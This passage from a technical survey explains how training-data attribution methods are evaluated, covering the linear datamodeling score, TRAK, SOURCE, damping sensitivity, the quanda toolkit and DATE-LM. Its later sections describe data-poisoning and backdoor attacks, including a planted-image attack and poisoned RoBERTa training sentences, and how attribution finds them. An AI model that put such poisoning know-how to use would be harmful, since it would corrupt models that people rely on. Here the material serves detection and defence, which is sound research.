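Retraining on groups of examples also shows the effects of redundant data. In *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026) built a task in which a small transformer had to chain three arithmetic relations. They divided the training data into 12 groups, with two interchangeable groups teaching each relation that a chain required. Removing any one group changed nothing, because its counterpart supplied the same examples, so every leave-one-out score was zero. When they used those scores to choose four groups to train on, the four covered all three relations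 in only 10% of cases. Sets chosen with a cubic regression, fitted to the results of retraining on 177 subsets, covered all three every time.

The move to groups took several years. Koh, Ang and colleagues studied them in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019). They found that predicted and actual effects correlated better when the damping was larger, according to Wang, Deng and colleagues in *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025). In 2022, Ilyas, Park and colleagues introduced datamodels, simple functions that predict a model's output from the list of examples in its training set. A year later, Park and colleagues turned the same prediction problem into a test for any attribution method.

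Large removals are hard on influence functions, whose linearization error rises sharply when many examples go at once.

### The linear datamodeling score

Park and colleagues call their test the linear datamodeling score (LDS). For a training set $S$ of $n$ examples and a query $z$, an evaluator computes it as follows.

1. Choose a fraction $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and draw $m$ random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_m$ of the training set, each with $\alpha n$ examples.
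2. Train a new model on each subset and record its measured behaviour on the query, $f(z;\theta(S_j))$.
3. Run the attribution method once, on the full training set, to get a score $\tau_i$ for each example. For each subset, add up the scores of the examples in it: $g(S_j)=\sum_{i\in S_j}\tau_i$.
4. Compute the Spearman correlation between the $m$ sums and the $m$ recorded outputs.
5. Do the same for other queries, using the same $m$ models, and average the correlations.

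In one line,

$$\mathrm{LDS}(\tau,z)=\rho\big(\{f(z;\theta(S_j))\}_{j=1}^{m},\;\{g(S_j)\}_{j=1}^{m}\big),$$

where $\rho$ is the Spearman correlation. A score of 1 means that the sums put the retrained models in exactly the right order, and a score near 0 means that they carry no information about the order. A positive $\tau_i$ has to mean that the example raises $f$, so if a method uses the opposite sign, the evaluator must flip it.

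Step 3 adds up the scores because most methods treat a group's importance as the sum of its members' importance. This is an axiom of some methods. In others, including influence functions, it follows from a first-order approximation in the examples' weights, which is a sum with one term per example.

Two models trained on the same subset can still differ by chance, which lowers the correlation even for a perfect method. In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) therefore train between 5 and 100 models on each of 100 subsets and average the outputs before computing the correlation. Juhan Bae was also first author of the 2022 paper that proposed the PBRF. His later work aims to predict the effects of changes to the data, so it uses the LDS and the removal of top-ranked examples.

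### An example with four documents

Suppose a training set contains four documents. Documents A and B state the same fact, while C and D are about something else. The measured behaviour is 1 if the model correctly answers a question about the fact and 0 otherwise. Training on either A or B is enough for a correct answer.

Removing A leaves B, removing B leaves A, and removing C or D makes no difference, so every leave-one-out effect is zero. Suppose a method gives A and B a score of 0.5 each and C and D a score of zero, and we test it on all six subsets of two documents.

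| Training subset | Sum of scores | Model's output |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1.0 | 1 |
| A, C | 0.5 | 1 |
| A, D | 0.5 | 1 |
| B, C | 0.5 | 1 |
| B, D | 0.5 | 1 |
| C, D | 0 | 0 |

Spearman correlation replaces the values with their ranks and gives tied values their average rank. From lowest to highest, the sums have ranks 1, 3.5 (four times) and 6. The outputs have rank 1 for the subset {C, D} and rank 4 for the other five subsets. The correlation between the two sets of ranks is $\sqrt{0.6}$, or about 0.77.

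The method loses points because its sum for A and B is higher than its sum for A and C, although the model answers equally well in both cases. No method that assigns fixed scores can exceed 0.77 at this subset size. The sum for any pair and the sum for the two remaining documents add up to the same total, so if C and D have the lowest sum, A and B must have the highest. The LDS also penalizes a method only mildly here for giving A nearly all the credit, since scores of 0.9, 0.1, 0 and 0 still reach 0.67.

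Leave-one-out scores get no LDS at all. Their sum is zero for every subset, and a correlation with a constant is undefined.

The LDS also depends on the size of the subsets, so an LDS figure means little without the value of $\alpha$. On subsets of one document, the scores 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0 get an LDS of 1, because the model answers correctly after training on A or B and fails after training on C or D. Every subset of three documents contains A or B, so the output is always 1 and the LDS is undefined, for the same reason that the leave-one-out effects were zero.

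### Removing the top-ranked examples

The brittleness test, which Bae, Lin and colleagues call subset removal counterfactual evaluation, measures whether a prediction depends on the training examples that a method ranks highest. The evaluator picks a query that the model classifies correctly, removes the $k$ training examples with the highest positive scores for it, retrains the model, and checks whether it now misclassifies the query. A method does well if removing only a few examples per query flips many predictions. Bae, Lin and colleagues use 100 test examples for each classification task and average over several training runs so that one chance misclassification does not count as a flip.

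In the four-document example, removing the two top-ranked documents, A and B, removes the answer. Leave-one-out scores do not favor any pair, and a random choice picks A and B one time in six.

The brittleness test covers a case that the LDS nearly always misses. Suppose 20 documents in a large collection state a fact, and any one of them is enough for the model to learn it. A random half of the collection leaves out all 20 about once in a million draws. A few hundred such subsets will almost certainly all include at least one of the documents, so the LDS will reflect whatever else varies between the subsets. The brittleness test removes all 20 deliberately, provided that the attribution method has found them and $k$ is at least 20.

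This test records only whether a prediction flipped, and it does not examine training examples that worked against the prediction. The retrained models have little further use, since each one lacks the examples that a particular method chose for a particular query. Testing ten methods on 100 queries takes 1,000 training runs for a single value of $k$, before any averaging over random seeds. With the LDS, all ten methods can share one set of models.

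### Methods designed to predict retraining

#### Datamodels and TRAK

The definition of the LDS suggests a way to score highly on it, which is to fit the scores to retraining results directly. That is how datamodels work. Ilyas, Park and colleagues trained models on many random subsets and fitted one coefficient per training example by a regression with a penalty on large coefficients:

$$\tau_{\mathrm{DM}}(z)=\arg\min_{\beta}\;\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Big(\beta^{\top}\mathbf{1}_{S_j}-f(z;\theta(S_j))\Big)^2+\mu\lVert\beta\rVert_1 .$$

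Here $\mathbf{1}_{S_j}$ is a list of ones and zeros showing which examples are in subset $j$, and $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty. The evaluator then tests the coefficients on subsets not used to fit them.

Park and colleagues report that a fitted datamodel's predictions correlate highly with the outputs of retrained models, and they call the approach an "oracle" of sorts. An accurate fit may require tens or even hundreds of thousands of trained models. Evaluators can best use a fitted datamodel to gauge how well any list of fixed scores could predict retraining results.

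TRAK is designed to make the same predictions from a handful of models. Park and colleagues compared it with other methods on a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10 and on a BERT model trained on QNLI, a language-inference dataset. TRAK could match datamodels on the LDS while running 100 to 1,000 times faster. Influence functions did much worse than TRAK. Gradient similarity and similarity of internal representations often pick out training examples that look convincing to a person, but they did not meaningfully predict the results of retraining.

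The formulas for TRAK and influence functions are too similar to conclude that TRAK estimates the right quantity and influence functions the wrong one. Wang and colleagues write out TRAK without its random projection as the query's gradient, times the inverse of a Gauss-Newton matrix, times a multiple of the example's gradient. That last factor equals the gradient of the example's loss apart from its sign, so the product is close to an influence function without damping. TRAK's averaging over several models may explain part of its advantage, which would fit its poor results when Wei and colleagues ran it on a single model.

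#### SOURCE and MAGIC

Bae, Lin and colleagues propose SOURCE, which accounts for the whole training run. Influence functions use only the final parameters, so they cannot reflect when an example appeared, how the learning rate changed, or whether training had several stages. Unrolling captures these details by applying the chain rule to every step of gradient descent. Changing an example's weight at one step shifts the parameters slightly, and each later step multiplies that shift by $I-\eta_kH_k$, where $\eta_k$ is the learning rate and $H_k$ the curvature on that step's batch. The example's estimated effect is the sum of the resulting shifts at the end of training.

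Exact unrolling requires storing every intermediate state of the run. The largest model to which anyone had applied it, as far as Bae, Lin and colleagues knew, had 300,000 parameters. SOURCE instead divides training into a few segments and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each one, estimating both from saved checkpoints. In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, this leads to a simple formula. In a direction with curvature $c$, a segment of $K$ steps at learning rate $\eta$ shifts the parameters by

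$$\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1-e^{-\eta Kc}}{c}$$

times the example's gradient. Wei and colleagues' analysis of further training gives nearly the same factor. Where the loss curves steeply, the second fraction is about $1/c$, as in the undamped influence function. Where the loss is almost flat, it is about $\eta K$, because gradient descent has had time to move only that far.

The damped influence function, which uses $1/(c+\lambda)$, behaves almost identically if $\lambda=1/(\eta K)$. For 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, that gives $\lambda=0.1$. The length of training then determines the damping, so nobody has to choose it by hand. With this damping, the influence function is approximately SOURCE with one segment.

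With more segments, SOURCE can handle a model trained first on one dataset and then on another. The second stage multiplies the effect of an example from the first by $e^{-\eta Kc}$ in each direction, with $\eta$, $K$ and $c$ taken from the second stage. Later training therefore erases the effect in directions where the loss curves steeply and preserves it where the loss is flat. An influence function can't separate the stages. Computing it on the two datasets together requires assuming that the final parameters are optimal for both, although the model may have partly forgotten the first.

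Bae, Lin and colleagues tested SOURCE on regression, image classification, text classification and language modelling, using models with 560,000 to 120 million parameters. They report that it outperformed existing methods at predicting the results of retraining without groups of examples and at finding examples whose removal flips a prediction. The advantage was clearest where training had not converged or had several stages, as expected from the method's derivation. SOURCE used six checkpoints, so it requires about six times as much computation as influence functions with EK-FAC. Averaging the parameters within each segment reduces this to one influence-function computation per segment.

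MAGIC, from Ilyas and Engstrom's *MAGIC: Near-Optimal Data Attribution for Deep Learning* (2025), also differentiates through training to estimate the effect of reweighting training examples. Heidari and colleagues point out that summing its scores gives an additive prediction, as it does for influence functions, TracIn and TRAK. Better derivatives alone therefore cannot raise the LDS above the ceiling for fixed scores.

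### The cost of retraining

Park and colleagues say that 100 to 500 models are enough to estimate the LDS. Averaging over several training runs on each subset multiplies this number. The largest setting that Bae, Lin and colleagues use has 100 subsets and 100 runs on each, so one experiment requires training 10,000 models. Deng and colleagues say that such evaluations take a prohibitive amount of compute for large generative models.

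The LDS takes much less computation than leave-one-out retraining, though. The number of models does not grow with the size of the training set, and the same models can be used for every query and every method. Researchers can also share the models. Wang and colleagues avoided much of the retraining for their study by reusing models from *dattri* (2024), a software library for attribution that defines the LDS as Park and colleagues do. Excluding retraining, the study's experiments on how sensitive methods are to their settings took about 100 hours on four A100 graphics processors.

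Evaluators can test attribution methods on larger models by studying fine-tuning. Heidari and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model, 96 times on different sets of at most 120 documents, starting each time from the same pre-trained model. Such an experiment can show how fine-tuning documents affect a model, but it cannot trace a behaviour to the pre-training data, which is the same in every run. For pre-training, an evaluator has to test a method on small models and assume that its accuracy carries over to larger ones, as Grosse and colleagues had to when they checked EK-FAC against the PBRF.

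### Whether adding up scores is fair

Adding up scores assumes that an example contributes the same amount whatever else is in the training set. This is false in the four-document example, where B raises the output by 1 if A is absent and has no effect if A is present. The best fixed scores still reach 0.77 in that example.

Heidari and colleagues give a harder case. A model succeeds only if its training data include at least one of groups 1 and 2 and at least one of groups 3 and 4. They score each group by its Shapley value, which is the average difference the group makes over all orders of adding the groups one by one. By symmetry, each group gets 1/4, so every pair sums to 1/2, although models trained on only four of the six pairs succeed. The LDS is therefore undefined, even though the scores are exactly right.

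In this case, any set of scores has an LDS of exactly zero unless it gives all six pairs the same sum. If one pair ranks above the middle by its sum, the pair formed by the other two groups ranks equally far below it. The two pairs either both succeed or both fail, so their contributions to the correlation cancel. A function that predicts the outcome for each subset directly can still reach a correlation of 1.

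Heidari and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice by training transformers on subsets of eight groups of data, again with two interchangeable groups for each relation that a chain required. They fitted several kinds of datamodel to 128 of the 256 possible subsets and tested them on unseen subsets containing four groups. They correlated the retraining results with each datamodel's summed Shapley values and, separately, with its direct predictions.

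| Datamodel | Summed scores (LDS) | Direct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.341 | 0.341 |
| Quadratic | 0.377 | 0.730 |
| Cubic | 0.381 | 0.735 |
| Radial basis function kernel | 0.386 | 0.738 |
| Tensor train | 0.358 | 0.697 |

The tensor train is one of the compact representations of interactions that Heidari and colleagues propose. The nonlinear datamodels lose about half their correlation when an evaluator reduces each one to a list of scores. An attribution method with an LDS of 0.35 on this task would do about as well as the scores from any of these datamodels, even though 0.35 might look poor next to a perfect score of 1.

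Heidari and colleagues designed that task to contain strong interactions. The size of the problem varies in other experiments. In the Qwen2-7B experiment, a linear datamodel explained 58% of the variance in the results for unseen subsets, while a single tensor datamodel explained 67%. This difference is comparable to the variation between data splits. They also tracked a model as it learned arithmetic from eight groups of data. Interactions accounted for up to about 66% of the variance between subsets during training, but only about 22% at the end.

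All of these experiments divide the data into a few large groups, and in the designed tasks, removing certain pairs of groups makes the model lose a skill entirely. A single photograph among the 50,000 in the CIFAR-10 training set rarely matters that much. This may be why linear datamodels predicted the results of image classifiers so well for Park and colleagues.

One argument for the LDS is that it tests attribution scores as people use them. Someone who wants to know the effect of removing several documents will add up their scores, and an evaluation should show when the result is wrong. This argument is reasonable, but a low LDS may mean either that the method estimated the scores badly or that no list of scores could have predicted the effects well by addition. These problems call for different remedies. Fitting a linear datamodel to the same retraining results helps to tell them apart,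 at least when there are enough retrained models for a good fit.

Heidari and colleagues conclude that the LDS can complement other measures but is not enough on its own for nonlinear datamodels. Rank correlations do not reflect the size of a change, so the researchers measure the error in the predicted change for users who need to know how much accuracy they will lose by deleting some data.

### Sensitivity to damping and other settings

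A method's LDS depends heavily on settings the user must choose. Wang and colleagues tested influence functions, TracIn, TRAK and LoGra (a related method that also projects gradients) on an MNIST network, a ResNet-9 for two classes of CIFAR images, and GPT-2. They varied one or two settings at a time and calculated the LDS from 50 retrained models. Raising the damping from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS of influence functions computed with the conjugate gradient method.

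The best value of one setting can also depend on another. Park and colleagues found that TRAK's LDS fell when they kept more dimensions in the random projection, although this discards less information. Wang and colleagues trace the fall to insufficient damping. With more dimensions, the matrix that TRAK inverts is closer to singular, and TRAK's default damping is zero. Once they tuned the damping, a larger projection gave a better LDS.

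The choice of checkpoint also affects the LDS. Scores computed from the model after five epochs worked best for the MNIST network but poorly for the ResNet-9. In some cases, scores from a later checkpoint had a lower LDS than scores from an earlier one. Wang and colleagues do not explain why.

These results weaken many published comparisons. Benchmarks mostly use the settings from the paper that introduced each method, but the best settings change with the model and dataset, so a method can rank below another because its defaults suit the benchmark less well. Tuning every method by its LDS would be fairer, but it requires retrained models for each new dataset, and someone who can train those models might have less need of an attribution method.

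Some of this sensitivity makes the LDS useful as a criterion. As damping increases, the LDS typically rises to a single peak and then falls, so retraining results show when damping has become excessive, which agreement with the PBRF cannot show.

Wang and colleagues also offer a way to choose the damping without retraining. They study an influence function that uses the matrix $F$, the average over training examples of each loss gradient times its own transpose. For a query with gradient $g$, they compute

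$$\xi=\frac{t_2}{\sqrt{t_1\,t_3}},\qquad t_k=g^{\top}(F+\lambda I)^{-k}Fg .$$

This number lies between 0 and 1 and approaches 1 when $\lambda$ is much larger than every eigenvalue of $F$. Wang and colleagues prove that more damping improves a close variant of the LDS that uses Pearson correlation, as long as $\xi$ is smaller than a second quantity. Computing that quantity would require retrained models, so as a rule of thumb they instead choose the $\lambda$ at which $\xi$, averaged over a set of test examples, is closest to 0.5.

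The threshold of 0.5 does not follow from the proof, and 0.4 and 0.6 worked about as well. In six experimental settings, from logistic regression to a transformer that generates music, the rule generally gave a much better LDS than no damping and often came close to the best value. It also worked for TRAK, which the analysis did not cover. Setting $\lambda$ to a fixed quantile of the eigenvalues of $F$ was unreliable for every quantile tested. The rule covers only damping, so users still have no way to choose the checkpoint with similarly little computation, although the checkpoint was among the settings to which most methods were most sensitive.

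## Judging by usefulness in finding bad data and choosing good data

People use attribution scores to decide which labels to check, which documents to delete, and which examples to train the next model on. In a downstream test, evaluators use a method's scores to make one of these decisions and measure how well it turned out.

One reason to evaluate methods this way is that it takes less compute. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) point out in *DATE-LM* that even the LDS requires hundreds of retrained models, which they consider infeasible for larger language models. A search for planted errors requires only one trained model.

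A good retraining score also doesn't show that a method is useful in practice. The LDS averages over random subsets, whereas someone cleaning a dataset deletes the few examples at the top of a ranking. The LDS can't show whether the user needed attribution at all. A moderation classifier that rates each document's toxicity may find toxic documents faster and more accurately than an attribution method, but it has no LDS because it makes no prediction about retrained models.

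Some attribution tools are not meant to estimate counterfactual effects. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a 2026 paper on a model called Steerling, describes a tool that returns the training passages whose internal representations are most similar to an output. Its developers rule out influence functions because the inverse Hessian is intractable at their scale, and they say they do not estimate the effect of removing an example. Comparing the tool's results with those of retraining would test a claim nobody has made for it, but a user can still measure whether the passages help with a task.

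### How evaluators build the tests

Tests on wrong labels follow Koh and Liang's spam experiment, in which the evaluator plants errors and ranks the training set by self-influence. There are two common ways to score the ranking. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) uses the probability that a randomly chosen mislabelled example ranks above a randomly chosen clean one, which is 0.5 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. Other evaluators plot the share of wrong labels found against the share of examples inspected and take the area under that curve. A random ranking again gets 0.5, but the best possible area depends on how many labels are wrong. If 10% are wrong, the area cannot exceed 0.95, because even with a perfect ranking the evaluator must inspect 10% of the examples to find them all.

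In a poisoning attack, someone adds training examples that cause the model to misclassify particular inputs. In a backdoor attack, which is one type of poisoning, those inputs contain a trigger, such as one pixel set to its maximum value. Testing an attribution method on poisoned data requires an attacked input as the query. The evaluator attributes the model's answer on that input and checks whether the poisoned training examples rank highest.

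To test unsafe-data filtering, the evaluator mixes a few toxic conversations into a large harmless set and trains a model on the mixture. Other toxic conversations, held out of training, serve as queries. The evaluator averages each training example's attribution scores over these queries and checks how high the planted conversations rank.

Data selection has no known correct answer to check a method's choices against. The method scores a large pool of candidate examples by their estimated effect on a model's performance on a reference set. The evaluator then trains a model on the highest-scoring examples and measures its accuracy on a benchmark, so evaluating each method takes at least one training run.

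### Precision, recall and the area under their curve

Suppose 100 of 10,100 training examples are bad, and a method flags its top 50, of which 40 are bad. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are bad, here 40 out of 50, or 0.8. Recall is the share of bad examples that the method flags, here 40 out of 100, or 0.4. Flagging more of the list raises recall and usually lowers precision. Plotting precision against recall for every cut-off gives a curve, and the area under it (AUPRC) summarises the whole ranking in one number. A common way to compute it is to average the precision at each bad example's position in the ranking.

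A perfect ranking has an AUPRC of 1. In a random ranking, the bad examples are spread evenly through the list, so precision is about 100/10,100 at any depth, and the AUPRC is about 0.01. So a score of 0.3, which may sound poor, is about 30 times that of a random ranking.

The AUPRC is stricter than the probability measure used for wrong labels. Suppose a ranking puts 900 clean examples first, then all 100 bad ones, then the other 9,100 clean ones. A random bad example outranks a random clean one 91% of the time, but a person checking the list from the top would read 900 clean examples before finding a bad one, and the AUPRC is only about 0.05. Evaluators therefore prefer the AUPRC when bad examples are rare.

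### The tests in quanda

*quanda* (Bareeva, Yolcu and colleagues, 2024) is a software toolkit that collects many of these tests. Research groups had developed the tests separately, with different assumptions and details, so their published results were often not comparable. The toolkit supplies altered datasets and trained models, so users don't have to plant the faults themselves. It includes the LDS and the following tests.

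| Test | What the evaluator does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Class detection | Looks up the class of the top-ranked training example for each query | Share of queries with the right class |
| Subclass detection | Groups classes under new labels, trains on those, and looks up the original class of the top-ranked example | Share of queries with the right original class |
| Mislabelling detection | Changes some labels and ranks the training set, usually by self-influence | Area under the curve of labels found |
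| Shortcut detection | Queries a model on inputs with a misleading feature that it is known to rely on | AUPRC for training examples with that feature |
| Mixed datasets | Adds a small set of images from a different dataset, all with one label | AUPRC for the added images |
| Model randomisation | Computes the scores again after randomising the model's parameters | Correlation between old and new scores, ideally near 0 |
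| Top-K cardinality | Collects the top-ranked examples for many queries | Number of different examples, where more is better |

Some of these tests are weak evidence of influence. A method gets a perfect score on class detection if it ranks training examples of the predicted class first, in any order, yet Koh and Liang found that many training images with the query's label were harmful. The toolkit also attributes the behaviour of a single model, which rules out TRAK's usual averaging across models.

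Bareeva and colleagues treat the last three tests in the table as heuristics, checks for properties that good scores should have. Model randomisation looks like a minimal requirement for explaining what a model learned, since scores that ignore the trained parameters can hardly do that. But a method can evidently be useful with information from the data and the architecture alone. In one of the tests in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, four methods beat a random ranking even with scores computed on an untrained network.

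The toolkit's current version adds tests of fact tracing for a fine-tuned GPT-2 model, along with ready-made benchmarks for text classification.

### Large losses help with wrong labels and hide poisoned data

Mislabelled examples usually have high losses and therefore large gradients. Self-influence uses an example's gradient twice, so a method that ranks examples by self-influence may find wrong labels mainly because their losses are high. This makes ranking by loss alone an essential baseline. Koh and Liang included it, but Bae and colleagues did not.

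A method that finds wrong labels using self-influence may still be unable to identify the training examples behind a particular answer. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to correct labels, but it matters to a developer investigating a strange answer. A poisoning test is more informative for that developer because it starts from a specific prediction.

*Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) describes a poisoning test that should have been easy for attribution methods. Networks were trained to distinguish frogs from airplanes on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, plus 150 handwritten zeros from MNIST labelled "airplane". Networks trained only on the photographs misclassified new zeros 47.5% of the time, close to guessing. Networks trained with the 150 zeros as well always classified new zeros as airplanes. The planted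 zeros clearly caused this, so a good attribution method should rank them first.

Hammoudeh and Lowd trained 30 networks and attributed each network's prediction for one new zero. They tested influence functions, two versions of TracIn, and representer points, which use only the last layer. None of the four methods consistently ranked the planted zeros among the top five training examples, and influence functions gave the highest scores to images of frogs.

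This happened because the networks learned the planted images so well that the losses on them were often several orders of magnitude below those on the photographs. By the chain rule, each example's gradient has as a factor the derivative of its loss with respect to the network's output. For the logistic loss, the size of that derivative is one minus the probability that the network gives to the correct label. An example predicted with probability 0.999 has a factor of 0.001, while one predicted with probability 0.6 has a factor of 0.4, which is 400 times as large. Hammoudeh and Lowd call this the low-loss penalty. It lets poorly fitted photographs displace the planted images from the top of the ranking.

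To fix this, they divide each gradient by its length before comparing it with the query's gradient, so that only its direction counts. This improved the methods' AUPRC by as much as 25 times, and planted zeros then consistently filled the top five places. The best method was GAS, a version of TracIn with this correction, which in effect averages the cosine similarity of gradients over saved checkpoints.

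They repeated the comparison on four published attacks. One hid 50 poisoned sentences among 67,349 film-review phrases used to train RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million parameters. GAS and a variant that corrects each layer separately found the poisoned examples almost perfectly in that attack and in a speech-recognition backdoor, and found most of them in two attacks on image classifiers. A specialised defence against one of the image attacks compares each example with its nearest neighbours. It had a poor AUPRC because it also removed many clean examples, up to 4.3% of them on average.

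The low-loss penalty is a defect only for some purposes. Deleting one of the 150 zeros leaves 149 others from which the model can learn the same thing, so its leave-one-out effect is close to zero and a low influence score may be right. But someone looking for poisoned data wants to find the whole group. The penalty therefore improves the influence function's results on wrong labels and worsens them on backdoors, and an evaluator who ran only one of these tests would be misled.

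Hammoudeh and Lowd also checked their correction on clean data by retraining. They chose CIFAR-10 images that a network sometimes misclassified, removed the training examples with the highest scores for each, and trained 20 new models. Removing examples chosen with the correction caused at least as many errors as removing those chosen without it, at every percentage of removals they tried. The correction therefore helps find influential groups even in data without planted unusual images.

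### Finding unsafe conversations

DATE-LM has three tasks: selecting data, filtering toxic or biased text, and tracing facts. It compares attribution methods with simpler methods under the same procedure. The attribution methods include Grad-Dot, Grad-Cos (which Jiao and colleagues call Grad-Sim), EK-FAC, DataInf, and LESS, which adjusts the gradients with a running average of their squared sizes and then takes the cosine. The simpler methods are BM25, representation similarity (Rep-Sim), and classifiers built for the task. Jiao and colleagues count Rep-Sim as a non-attribution baseline because it does not estimate an example's effect on the model, but quanda includes it among attribution methods.

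For the filtering task, Jiao and colleagues took 10,000 harmless conversations and added either 97 unsafe ones from ToxicChat, 66 from XSTest-response, or 70 from JailbreakBench. They fine-tuned three language models on each mixture. In a harder version, the harmless data also included between 66 and 121 conversations in which the assistant refuses a toxic request. These resemble the unsafe examples in topic and style, but a developer would want to keep them. The table shows the AUPRC averaged over the three collections, first without the refusals and then with them.

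| Method | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rep-Sim | 0.672 / 0.498 | 0.759 / 0.597 | 0.989 / 0.585 |
| Grad-Dot | 0.522 / 0.326 | 0.550 / 0.302 | 0.371 / 0.234 |
| Grad-Cos | 0.584 / 0.466 | 0.686 / 0.510 | 0.567 / 0.442 |
| LESS | 0.704 / 0.515 | 0.695 / 0.481 | 0.627 / 0.372 |
| DataInf | 0.563 / 0.328 | 0.552 / 0.304 | not run |
| EK-FAC | 0.571 / 0.313 | 0.609 / 0.334 | not run |

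All these figures are far above chance, which is below 0.01 here. But every average fell when the refusals were present, because the methods ranked many of them as unsafe. The classifiers' scores hardly changed. WildGuard, a language model trained to recognise harmful content, went from 0.827 to 0.817, and Llama Guard went from 0.782 to 0.766. Other classifiers, including OpenAI's moderation service at 0.269, did worse than most attribution methods on the easier version.

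Results varied widely between the collections, which the averages don't show. On JailbreakBench, whose conversations have a regular structure, every gradient method scored at least 0.999 with both of the smaller models. Adding refusals lowered EK-FAC's score there from 1.000 to 0.373 with Pythia, but on ToxicChat it raised Grad-Cos's score from 0.106 to 0.362 with the same model. Safe look-alikes still seem essential for a realistic test, and *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) applies the idea to backdoors by including harmless records that contain the trigger.

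The choice of queries made an even larger difference. Jiao and colleagues normally used held-out unsafe prompts and responses from the same dataset as the planted examples. When they replaced those responses with the model's own unsafe ones, the gradient methods' AUPRC for Pythia on JailbreakBench dropped from about 1 to between 0.002 and 0.007, which is no better than chance. They attribute this to noisy gradients. The drop matters because a developer who has seen a model misbehave and wants to know why would naturally start with the model's own response.

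These results support using a classifier when a good one exists for the kind of data being sought. A classifier needs neither the trained model nor gradients, and it can screen data before training. Attribution is more attractive for a fault that no classifier covers, because it can start from a few examples (between 10 and 30 in DATE-LM). But Rep-Sim can start from the same examples with much less computation, so it is the baseline an attribution method should have to beat.

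### Removing the flagged conversations and retraining

Finding unsafe examples is useful mainly because removing them should make the model safer. Jiao and colleagues tested this by deleting the 30 highest-ranked examples, retraining the model, and having GPT-4o grade its answers from 1 to 5. The table shows the percentage of Llama-3.1-8B's answers that received the worst grade when the training data contained no refusals. GradSafe is a detector that compares an example's gradients with those of known unsafe examples.

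| Training data | ToxicChat | XSTest-response | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| All unsafe examples included | 40.7 | 86.0 | 60.0 |
| Top 30 removed, Rep-Sim | 29.3 | 80.0 | 74.0 |
| Top 30 removed, GradSafe | 30.7 | 80.0 | 70.0 |
| Top 30 removed, WildGuard | 27.3 | 86.0 | 58.7 |
| Top 30 removed, LESS | 22.7 | 72.0 | 55.3 |
| No unsafe examples | 32.0 | 62.0 | 56.0 |

Of the four filtering methods, LESS gave the lowest percentage on all three collections here and in all six comparisons on the smaller models. Yet Rep-Sim detected unsafe conversations much better for this model, with an AUPRC of 0.989 against 0.627 for LESS. One explanation is that LESS tends to find the unsafe conversations that affect the model more. A detector gets equal credit for each unsafe example, however little that example changed the model.

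The individual figures are too noisy to establish this. Using LESS to remove 30 of the 97 ToxicChat examples apparently produced a safer model than removing all 97. Removing the examples Rep-Sim chose from the JailbreakBench data made the model worse than removing nothing. Jiao and colleagues averaged over five rounds of answers, but this does not account for variation between training runs. The consistency of LESS across nine comparisons is better evidence than the size of any one difference.

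### Choosing data for training

For pre-training, Jiao and colleagues started with a one-billion-parameter model that had been trained for 10,000 or 30,000 steps. They used each method to choose 100,000 passages from a pool of one million web passages, then trained the model on those passages for another 200 steps. The reference set was LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The table gives the average accuracy on seven other benchmarks and the computation relative to random selection.

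| Method | After 10,000 steps | After 30,000 steps | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.73 | 49.83 | 1 |
| BM25 | 47.49 | 50.26 | 1 |
| Rep-Sim | 47.54 | 50.23 | 4.3 |
| Grad-Cos | 47.56 | 50.26 | 11 |
| MATES | 47.76 | 50.13 | 1.13 |
| EDU classifier | 47.73 | 50.63 | 1.07 |

MATES trains a small model to predict how much one training step on a passage would change the loss on the reference set. The EDU classifier rates a passage's educational value without using the model or the reference set. Retraining with another seed changed these averages by up to 0.1, so MATES's lead over EDU after 10,000 steps could be due to the seed alone. EDU's lead after 30,000 steps is too large for that. BM25 did as well as Grad-Cos after 30,000 steps with about a tenth of the computation.

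More accurate attribution scores would probably not have closed the gap with EDU. Jiao and colleagues also selected passages by their directly measured effect, training for one step on a passage and recording the change on the reference set. That gave 50.36, still below EDU. The choice of LAMBADA as the reference set may matter more, since the result of a data-selection test depends on both the attribution method and the reference set.

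The result also depends on how the evaluator turns scores into a selection. Taking only the highest scores can produce many similar passages. Jiao and colleagues counter this by adding random noise to the scores, and they report each method's result at the best of up to four noise levels. Some levels made attribution worse than random selection. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) instead scores a whole subset by how much the uncertainty at a query would rise without it, which favours a varied selection.

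For fine-tuning, the methods chose 10,000 of 200,000 instructions to improve an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on one benchmark at a time: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (arithmetic problems), or BBH (reasoning).

| Method | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, range of three selections | 59.4–60.9 | 59.1–60.1 | 65.3–66.3 |
| BM25 | 59.5 | 60.2 | 62.5 |
| Rep-Sim | 61.2 | 59.2 | 65.9 |
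| RDS+ | 62.4 | 59.6 | 66.9 |
| Grad-Cos | 58.4 | 57.8 | 65.5 |
| LESS | 60.0 | 59.5 | 64.2 |

RDS+ is a form of representation similarity that averages over all the words in an example, weighting some positions more than others. It beat all three random selections on MMLU and BBH. Both gradient methods fell below the random average on every benchmark, despite needing nearly twice as much computation as RDS+. LESS normally combines three checkpoints, but Jiao and colleagues used one to keep the comparison equal, so the usual version might do better.

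### Tracing false facts

In the third DATE-LM task, a method must find the training examples that taught a model something false. Jiao and colleagues chose 20 answers, such as "Italy", from a collection of simple facts and replaced each with the same wrong one, such as "Canada", in half of the relevant training examples. After fine-tuning, a model might say that a person who died in Italy died in Canada, even though that claim appears in no training example. These wrong answers are the queries, and the method has to find the corrupted examples among 5,473.

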